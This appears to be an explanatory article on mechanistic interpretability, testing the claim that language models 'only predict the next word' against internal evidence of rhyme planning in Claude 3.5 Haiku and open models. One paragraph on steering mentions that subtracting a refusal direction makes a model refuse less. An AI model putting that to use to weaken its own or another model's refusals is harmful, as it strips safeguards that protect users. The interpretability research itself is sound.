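# Popular explanations of how language models reason, tested against evidence from inside the models

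## How a claim about behaviour can be checked inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and every chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude is built on one. Users of these chatbots have said that they only ever pick the next word, that they have memorised their sums, and that they cannot see the letters in a word. Each of these is a behavioural explanation, an account of how a model works inferred only from its inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead gather internal evidence (also called mechanistic evidence) by measuring the activity inside the network while it runs, or by changing that activity and recording the effect on the output. There is now internal evidence for or against eight popular explanations. Judging it requires some familiarity with the parts of the network and a few research tools.

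### From text to a prediction

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by nostalgebraist. GPT-2 receives the word "autoregressive" as several tokens, the first of which is "aut". Given the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to those probabilities.

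"Next-token prediction" can refer to a model's training objective or to the way it produces output. In training, developers feed the network a great deal of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. To produce output, software picks one token from the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The training objective rewards a good prediction however the network arrived at it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that a model develops its own strategies for solving problems during training. The developers did not write these strategies and cannot simply read them from the model.

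At the start of a forward pass each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in a large version of GPT-2). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately and transforms the information there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so each position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

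$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share but before the MLP has. Repeat the step through all the layers and the final vector is a plain sum: the starting vector plus one contribution from every attention module and every MLP. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, this lets researchers examine what a single part contributes without having to interpret the whole network at once.

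The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a small mechanism that shows how a model's parts work together. In the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C. An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. In a two-layer model that has only attention, a head in the first layer adds a trace of each token to the vector at the next position, so the vector at C also contains a trace of B. A head in the second layer, working at the final B, matches that trace and copies C forward, which raises the probability of C. Researchers call a set of connected parts like this a circuit.

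### One output, several possible mechanisms

In that case, an outside observer would see only a model that continues patterns. The same difficulty arises with a sum. A chatbot could use different methods to answer 27 + 45 with 72. It might look up the answer in a table stored during training, without adding anything. It might add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2, carry 1, and add 2 + 4 + 1 to get 7. Or it might estimate, adding 45 to a bit under 30, and get 72 because the estimate was good enough this time.

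Testing a model on more sums can help identify its method, up to a point. A model that relies on a memorised table should fail on pairs missing from its training data, one that carries digits should make more errors when a sum has many carries, and one that estimates should miss by small amounts. But a model that gets every sum right leaves no errors to study, and one that mixes methods may make errors that fit none of them well. Barez and colleagues note more generally that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts. The difference may appear only when the inputs change.

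Researchers can disagree about how different two mechanisms are. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 comes to 2. With the same training set, small changes to the settings and starting weights led to what they described as qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran several in parallel. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two network designs behind that contrast. They studied whole groups of neurons, where earlier work had interpreted individual ones, and compared hundreds of circuits. They concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. Whether two networks use the same mechanism therefore depends partly on the level of description, which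 a claim about mechanism needs to specify to be clear.

### Reading information out of a model

The simplest tool is the linear probe. To look for a carry in sums like the one above, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand of them, saves the residual stream at some layer each time, and labels each saved vector by whether the sum involves a carry. She then fits a simple classifier, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a cut-off, and tests it on new sums. If it does well, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels as a baseline, because a flexible enough classifier can score well on almost anything.

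A successful probe shows that the carry is encoded in the model's activity, meaning that a researcher can recover it from there. It does not show that the model uses the carry, which would require the model's output to depend on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the researcher training the probe separately from the model, so the probe may pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

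*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) reports an experimental example of this gap. At nearly every location the researchers considered, probes detected information about how paired noun phrases relate. But when the researchers swapped activity between runs, the output changed accordingly at only some of those locations.

The logit lens is another way of reading, and it needs no training. A model converts its final vector into a score for every token, called a logit, by multiplying it with a matrix $W_U$. The lens applies the same matrix early, to the vector at layer $\ell$:

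$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if its computation stopped at a given layer. In GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* found that predictions commonly went from nonsense in some very early layers, to words of roughly the right kind, to good guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed a continuation towards "autoreceptor", then "autoregressive" in later layers.

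The same post has an example of what the lens can miss. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word until then, but in a form that the lens did not translate. Researchers have since built variants such as the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activity at a given layer tends to affect later output. A reading from any of these lenses suggests what the activity encodes, but it does not show whether the model uses it.

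### Changing a model's activity during a run

Researchers find out what a model uses by intervening on it. The crudest method is ablation, which sets the activity of a component or feature to zero, or to its average over many texts, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Amnesic probing is a more precise variant that removes only the direction a probe uses from the activation vector. If the behaviour gets worse, it depended on what was removed. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the removed part, because another part of the network may hold the same information.

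Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites the output of one MLP with the saved output from the Louvre run, and checks how far the model's scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the landmark's identity affects the answer.

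In patching, the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. The two prompts above differ only in the landmark, so patching between them isolates its effect. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model represents the prompt's language. By contrast, ablating an MLP on the Colosseum prompt could disturb how the model handles English, landmarks, or factual statements in general.

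Copying activity from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, for example when a step needs two inputs at once, because restoring only one doesn't restore the step but damaging either one breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda add that any result holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher tried.

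Steering adds or removes a direction during a run. One common recipe is to average a model's activity over requests that it refuses, subtract the average over requests that it answers, and treat the difference as a direction $v$ associated with refusal. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream,

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The number $\alpha$ sets how hard the push is. A consistent effect is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, although a very hard push may produce effects that the same activity does not have in an ordinary run.

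Reading a model's activity and changing it work best together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a small model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Using probes, researchers could read from the model's activity whether a given square was black, white or blank. They then altered the activity the probes had relied on, and the model's output changed as it should if the board had been different. This showed that the model used the board state as well as encoding it.

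### How researchers build an attribution graph

Researchers need a guess about what to look for before they can use a probe or a patch. They can get one from an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which internal features influenced which others and the output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with one recognisable concept. Individual neurons make poor features because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using a much larger set of units. The training penalises both errors in the imitation and too much activity, so only a few units are active at a time.

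In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the outputs of a model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated outputs at that layer and every later one. The researchers label the features by hand, mostly by looking at the texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. In one demonstration, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

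The researchers first replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The resulting replacement model is easier to interpret but imperfect. The best version for the 18-layer model picks the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of test prompts. The researchers then correct the replacement model for the single prompt they want to study by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node, which nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original run. On this prompt, the corrected version matches the original model's activity and output exactly.

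With those parts fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product, the activity of the source feature times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The incoming influences on a feature add up to its total input. Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why attention moved it there. In the acronym example, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the output through the attention patterns.

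A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the nodes and connections that matter least to the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes remain, so the researchers group those with the same role. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. After grouping, the graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading through features for the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG".

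So far, all of this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original one. Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features, one at a time, to the negative of its normal activity. Suppressing a word's group reduced the activity of the features for that word's initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted.

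In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The study produced well-known findings about rhyme and addition. They treated the graphs as hypotheses and fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions. They gave most weight to changes in the model's output, because some changes in internal features follow automatically from how the intervention works.

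### From a popular explanation to a test

The procedure is the same for all eight explanations, and it starts by putting the claim in its fairest form. For "It has just memorised its sums", the fairest form is that training stored the answers to small sums and the model retrieves them whole. A version that required the model to have seen every sum in exactly the user's words would be easy to refute. A table of stored answers is not absurd, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99.

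The next step is to work out how the claim's predictions about activity inside the network differ from those of other explanations. If the model retrieves 72 whole, activity specific to the pair 27 and 45 should lead to the answer without passing through a carried digit. If the model carries the 1, some activity should represent that digit, and suppressing it should tend to turn 72 into 62. A finding that both explanations predict, such as a probe identifying the two numbers the user typed, is not evidence for one over the other.

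The next step is to compare the claim with what researchers found. The kind of claim determines which evidence counts. A claim about how a model reaches its answer is about what the model uses, so testing it requires an intervention. If the claim is that a model lacks some piece of information, a sound probe that recovers the information is direct evidence against it. A probe that fails is only weak evidence for the claim, since the information may be there in a form the probe cannot detect. The evidence needed also depends on the claim's scope. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs: one good example refutes "models never do this", but it takes many prompts and several models to support "models usually do".

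## How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

Newspapers and magazines often say that a language model only predicts the next word. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that chatbots produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column, quotes his version and attacks the claim. People usually conclude from the claim that a system that picks one word at a time can't look ahead, so it can't work towards anything.

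### An argument from a failed poem

The best public case for this conclusion came from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft otherwise thought highly of the model they tested, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Section 8 discusses what the model's way of writing seemed to prevent. The researchers asked for a short poem whose last line used the words of the first line in reverse order and still made grammatical sense. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and ended with the same words backwards, which is not an English sentence.

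The first line is the hard part of this task. "Dogs chase cats" still makes sense with its words reversed, but most sentences don't, so a writer needs the last line in mind when choosing the first. GPT-4 wrote an opening that left it no good ending. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that the model relies on "a local and greedy process" of generating the next word. In computer science, a greedy procedure takes the best immediate option at each step without considering later steps.

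Poetry has also convinced some people that models do plan ahead. The 2026 LessWrong forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* argues that a model which can't go back and revise has to plan at least a line ahead to write even half-decent rhymes, because otherwise it would keep reaching the end of a line with no suitable word left. The post also cites Anthropic's research, but it bases this part of its argument only on how models behave.

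But a model could rhyme without a plan. If the first line of a couplet is about grabbing a carrot and ends in "grab it", words like "hunger" and "starving" are fairly likely in the second line whatever its last word is. Once the model has written them, "rabbit" fits both the sense and the sound, and the model only has to combine the two when it picks the last word. A model trained on a lot of verse would be especially good at this, because lines that rhyme with "grab it" tend to contain words that lead up to "rabbit" or "habit". It could reach a rhyme by following those correlations. So neither GPT-4's bad poem nor a good one would show whether models plan.

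### Three meanings of "only predicts the next token"

People disagree partly because they use the same phrase to describe a model's training objective, how it produces output, and what the network computes along the way.

As a description of training, it is accurate for the first stage. Developers adjust the weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of a text and $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. Each term in the sum concerns a single next token, but the terms share their computation. Attention lets every later position read from earlier ones, so whatever the network computes at the end of one line of verse affects its prediction of the next word and of all the words after that. If finding a rhyme early makes a word seven places later easier to predict, training will tend to strengthen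 that computation, even if it is no help with the very next word. The LessWrong post makes this point against the idea that a next-token objective must produce last-minute computation.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 blog post, says the popular claim confuses two levels: the objective that shaped a network and the steps the network goes through. The post compares this to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Its example is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks, where guessing the next token is the whole task. Even there, the network tracks how many characters the current line has and compares that with the expected length, using curved shapes in a six-dimensional space. This is a good argument that the objective leaves the mechanism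 open, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism involves any words beyond the next one.

The training description is also incomplete for chatbots. After the first stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses and the developers adjust its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The Argument gives the example of the original GPT-2, which had only the first stage. When given the question "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented history and never answered.

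The column infers from these later stages that Harper's statement is false of ChatGPT. One reader commented that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the output, since Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one token per forward pass and can't take a token back. But that would be true however much the network had computed beforehand, just as someone dictating a letter says one word at a time even if they have already planned the sentence.

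"So it can't look ahead" follows only if the phrase makes a stronger claim, that the network never represents a word beyond the next one in a way that affects what it writes. This claim is about the inside of the model, and it is the only one of the three that evidence of planning can refute.

### What would count as a plan

Being able to predict a later word from the model's activity doesn't by itself show that the model planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from its activity, but the model would have no need to plan them.

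They therefore define planning by what a representation causes. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, this representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits into.

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and features for Austin are already active at "Texas". If ablating them there stopped the model from writing "Austin", that would be forward planning. It would probably not be backward planning, because a model can predict the intervening "is" without knowing which city comes next.

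If Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises the second line of the carrot couplet, it would choose a word that fits both the rhyme and the meaning only just before the line ends. Features for "rabbit" would play no part at the start of the line, and changing the activity there would have no particular effect on the ending. If the model plans, features for the candidate word would be active before the line begins. Suppressing them there should change the ending and, if the model also plans backwards from that word, some of the words leading up to it.

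Anthropic's researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan, according to the company's post about the study. They guessed that Claude wrote without much forethought until the end of the line, where they expected to find two parallel paths, one ensuring that the last word made sense and the other that it rhymed. They weren't looking for a plan, though their method still leaves room for judgement in labelling and grouping features.

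### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They chose the most likely token at each step, a greedy procedure that doesn't look ahead, so any planning had to happen inside the network. They then built an attribution graph to trace what had promoted "rabbit".

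Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote any of the second line, features for two words that could end it, "rabbit" and "habit", were active on the newline token between the lines. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, promoted features for rhymes with that sound, which promoted the features for the two candidates. Other features in the full graph promoted words with an "ab" sound, like the one in "grab". The graph connects the candidate features to features at the last position before the rhyme, which the researchers labelled "say rabbit" because they raise the probability of that word.

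As far as the study shows, the plan seems to consist of the planned word's ordinary feature being active several words early. In later experiments, Lindsey and colleagues used a "green" feature that had played this planning role in another poem. The same feature responds to the word green in many contexts, including misspellings.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph by intervening at the newline. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model write the line again, it ended in "habit", the other candidate. When they injected "green", the line made sense and ended in "green", although it no longer rhymed. They also sampled the second line 500 times in each experiment and found that the model restructured the whole line to reach the new ending.

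The researchers also tried the intervention at different tokens, one at a time. Each time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, activated the "green" feature, and measured the probability that the last word would change. The intervention had an effect only at the newline. This helps to rule out the explanation that the "green" feature simply makes the model more likely to say "green" next. If it did only that, the intervention should work best just before the last word and have little effect on the ending seven words earlier.

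Jacopin (2026) argues in *Planning or Improvisation?* that successful steering at a single position is evidence of planning here because the position is the newline, where features for the planned word are active before the line begins. If that position were the one right before the rhyme, the result would also be compatible with improvisation. Jacopin also points out that the study doesn't report how strong the steering was, which makes it hard to judge how far it exceeded the activity in an ordinary run. This matters less for the suppression experiment than for the injection of "green", because suppression acted on features the model had activated itself, and the line then ended on a word that was already a candidate.

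The evidence so far is mainly of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers built another graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed this part of the line to suit "habit" instead. Unlike "The capital of Texas is Austin", this line could continue in many ways after "His hunger was". A comparison is a natural choice if the line will end with an animal, but a line ending in "habit" doesn't need "like". The later word therefore affected which earlier word the model wrote, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning requires.

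Lindsey and colleagues think the model was doing more than predicting its own future output, because it had two candidate endings active and nudging it towards one of them changed what it wrote. This is a reasonable but modest use of the word "planning". The experiments show the model holding a couple of possible last words and writing towards one, not drafting several complete lines and comparing them.

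### From one couplet to 25 poems

A result from a single couplet could be a fluke, so the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features across a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. They don't report how often it would have done so without the injection, but the rate must have been low for poems about moonlight or boxes of books.

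The lines are more informative than the percentage. One poem began "Boxes of books, a reader's delight". With "green" injected, the model continued "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". With "rabbit", it wrote about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In both cases the earlier words lead up to the ending. Other lines are clumsier. A verse about a bot named Claude went on "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit", in a poem about rain, ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word, and the researchers may have counted close matches towards the 70 per cent.

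Injecting a word shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can write towards an ending once the feature for that word is active. It does not show how often the model activates such a feature without intervention, and the evidence on that is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have lacked features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan, but the study does not establish which explanation is right. There is good evidence that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but not that it always does.

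The couplet refutes the claim that language models never represent a later word, but it is much weaker evidence of how common planning is. Jacopin did not recover a plan at the newline in four small open models, and Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in the couplets of Qwen-3 models. However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) could redirect the same carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 about half the time by intervening at the newline (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

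The rabbit couplet doesn't show what happened inside GPT-4 when it failed to write the reversed poem, because Bubeck and colleagues studied a different model and had no access to its internal activity. Still, a model could manage the couplet and fail at the reversed poem. The couplet requires the model to settle on one later word and choose words that lead to it, while the reversed poem requires an opening line that also works with its words in the opposite order, which means settling most of two lines at once. GPT-4's failure was good evidence that it couldn't plan that poem in one go, but Bubeck and colleagues were wrong to treat it as evidence about how the model generates text in general.

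### An acronym put together at the last moment

An output can look planned without involving a plan, as in an example from Ameisen and colleagues. A small research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and a user might think the model had the acronym ready and then spelled it out.

The attribution graph shows three parallel paths, each promoting the first letter of one word in its correct position. The paths meet at features for "DA" followed by another letter and features for "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there.

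The model does have features for the whole acronym, "DAG", but only in layer 13 or later of its 18 layers, at the last position before the output. To test the role of these late layers, the researchers suppressed the "Analytics" features over longer and longer ranges of layers. Their method prevents knock-on effects within the chosen range, so the "DAG" features can't respond to the change when the range covers them. The effect on "DAG" shrank as the range extended over the late layers, which fits the idea that "Analytics" acts mostly through them.

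How the model divides text into tokens matters here too. Its vocabulary has a special token that works like a caps lock key, and after it "DAG" is a single token, so the acronym is the next token when the model represents it. This is not forward planning, because Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires a word at least two tokens ahead. It can't be backward planning either, because there are no words in between for the acronym to shape. If the vocabulary had split the acronym into D, A and G, a "DAG" feature that was active before the D and caused the later letters would have been a small plan.

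Both graphs end in similar features, which promote a particular word just before the model outputs it. In the couplet, "say rabbit" received input from "rabbit" features that were active at the newline, before the line began. In the acronym, the "DAG" features received their input from the initials, with no earlier representation of the finished word. The Anthropic researchers had expected to find a similar circuit behind the rhyme, with parallel paths that meet only at the end. The acronym comes from a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the comparison isn't perfect. But it shows that attribution graphs don't always contain a plan, which makes the plan in the couplet harder to dismiss as an artifact of the method.

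## Whether other models plan their rhymes

The rabbit couplet comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nobody outside Anthropic can examine that model's internals. Several groups have since searched for planned rhymes in open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and their main conclusions conflict. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the newline in any of them.

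Much of this conflict arises because the groups defined a plan differently and looked for it in different parts of the text. The models themselves also differ, and nobody has fully explained why.

### A plan two tokens long

Hanna and Ameisen started with a much easier task than poetry. They gave models the words "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". That phrase is about the shortest text that could involve both forward and backward planning as they define them, because a model can only choose between "a" and "an" if it already represents something about the noun that follows.

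They ran 458 descriptions like this one, 105 of which called for "an", through five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The middle sizes did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Not knowing the answer doesn't explain the failures, because in a companion task that began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", small models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

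Attribution graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model showed that features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article, and fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero, the model got worse at "an" but not at "a", which it seems to write by default. In cases that the models had got wrong, multiplying the noun features by five greatly improved performance on "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

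Two other explanations don't require a plan. The first is that the "accountant" feature might directly raise the score of "an" because the two often occur together. The researchers tested this by repeating the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that only the direct effect remained. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps such as the "say an" features. The second is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for "is 1" in the sentence about dogs, where the researchers found the same pattern.

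The result doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. When models had to choose between "el" and "la" in a Spanish version of the task, even the largest did poorly on "la", and the interventions had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for one common task at a time.

### Future words that a probe can read

They insist on causal evidence partly because of a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues, who asked models to write stories and trained probes on the models' activity at the prompt. The probes could predict properties of the upcoming text, and the study treated this success as planning.

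Hanna and Ameisen rebuilt one of these experiments. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. On Meta's Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, it scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in every layer but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activity at that token, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the other prompt's animal should have appeared in the story. It appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and most of the time the original animal stayed.

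This is good evidence that the models made little use of the information the probe decoded, but weaker evidence that they had no plan. A plan could be spread over several tokens, and the experiment replaced only one. Llama-3 8B also responded more than the Qwen models did. Still, the stories give little sign of preparation. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives could describe almost any animal. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a later study of story events, measures separately whether future events can be decoded and whether steering changes them.

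### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. One couplet it completed reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The attribution graph for this couplet looks rather different from the one for the rabbit. The model writes the first half of the second line with little sign of having planned its last word. Near the end of the line, features that track the position in a line of verse become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. This brings in features for the sound "-ayed", which stay active until the model writes "laid". When the researchers suppressed the features that signal the approaching end of a line, the larger models mostly stopped rhyming, although their lines remained fluent.

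To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, a large effect given how often they rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. It fits the definition, but it is a minimal kind of plan. A feature for "-ayed" at the end of "stayed" may just record the sound the model has read, which doesn't require the model to have chosen a word that rhymes with it.

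Backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to lead to a planned rhyme, would be more convincing, but the evidence for it was mostly negative. Steering the model towards a new rhyme did change the words in the middle of the line. To test whether those changes helped set up the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the old line and the new one, kept steering towards the new rhyme, and let the model supply the missing word. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the new middle words didn't make the rhyme noticeably easier to reach.

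A few exceptions appeared in the larger models. In some couplets that ended "in the night", a feature for "night" was active before the phrase began. Boosting that feature in unrelated children's stories could turn "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night", so the model sometimes produced the words leading up to "night" as well as "night" itself. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of steered outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had adapted the words before it.

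### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no transcoder, which let them test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten rhyme sounds. To push a model from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged its activity over 85 lines for each sound, subtracted the "-ick" average from the "-ain" average, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at a single token near the end of the first line.

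After steering, most models rhymed with the new sound about as often as they had with the original one. Given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, normally favoured "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, the line ended in "sun and rain" instead of "every trick".

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. "And stood for years, enduring every" contains no instruction to rhyme with "brick". If the model still ends it with an "-ick" word more often than expected by chance, the earlier words must make that sound more likely. All the models passed. When the lines had been written under steering, the models completed them with the new sound at close to the usual rate. The subject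 of the first line hadn't changed, so a tendency of poems about houses to end in certain words can't easily explain this result.

This seems to contradict the Qwen-3 result, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model already had the target sound when it filled the gap, and a modest contribution from the middle words could easily be missed. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive because it removed every other source of the sound. It is reasonable to conclude that many models adjust a line slightly to fit its rhyme, though they may not have chosen the final word at the start.

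In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers tried to steer the models towards a particular word, "night" or "light", either of which would rhyme. They could change the word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in the larger Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between sounds. So the open models mostly seem to carry a rhyme sound forward, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit".

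Outside poetry, Maar and colleagues steered models' answers to simple questions, for example from "elephant" to "whale", and the article before the noun shifted to match in all 23 models. They also asked Gemma3 27B how many keys remain if 4 out of 7 are lost. When they steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone does not explain that answer. At least for this question, steering had changed a representation of the number itself, which then affected the verb.

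### Rhymes encoded at the newline and never used

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model that Maar and colleagues tested. But steering at the newline, where Anthropic's researchers had found the plan for "rabbit", had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

If a researcher changes the activity at "brick", the last word of the first line, so that it resembles the activity at "pain", the model may behave as if it had read a different first line. Any method of rhyming would then give a different result, even looking up the sound at the last possible moment. A newline has no sound, so if the rhyme depends on activity there, earlier computation must have moved information about the rhyme to that position.

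Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied this position in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the final rhyming word from the model's activity at the newline, about eight tokens earlier. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did far better. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline also predicted the rhyming word clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

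The probe results alone suggest that all three families plan. Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on the information the probes detected. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to be rhymed, for example "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear", each followed by "and hoped that". They copied activity from the model's run on the second prompt into its run on the first and counted how often the line ended in a rhyme for "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

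When they replaced the activity at one token in all layers at once, these shares of the lines switched to the other rhyme:

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
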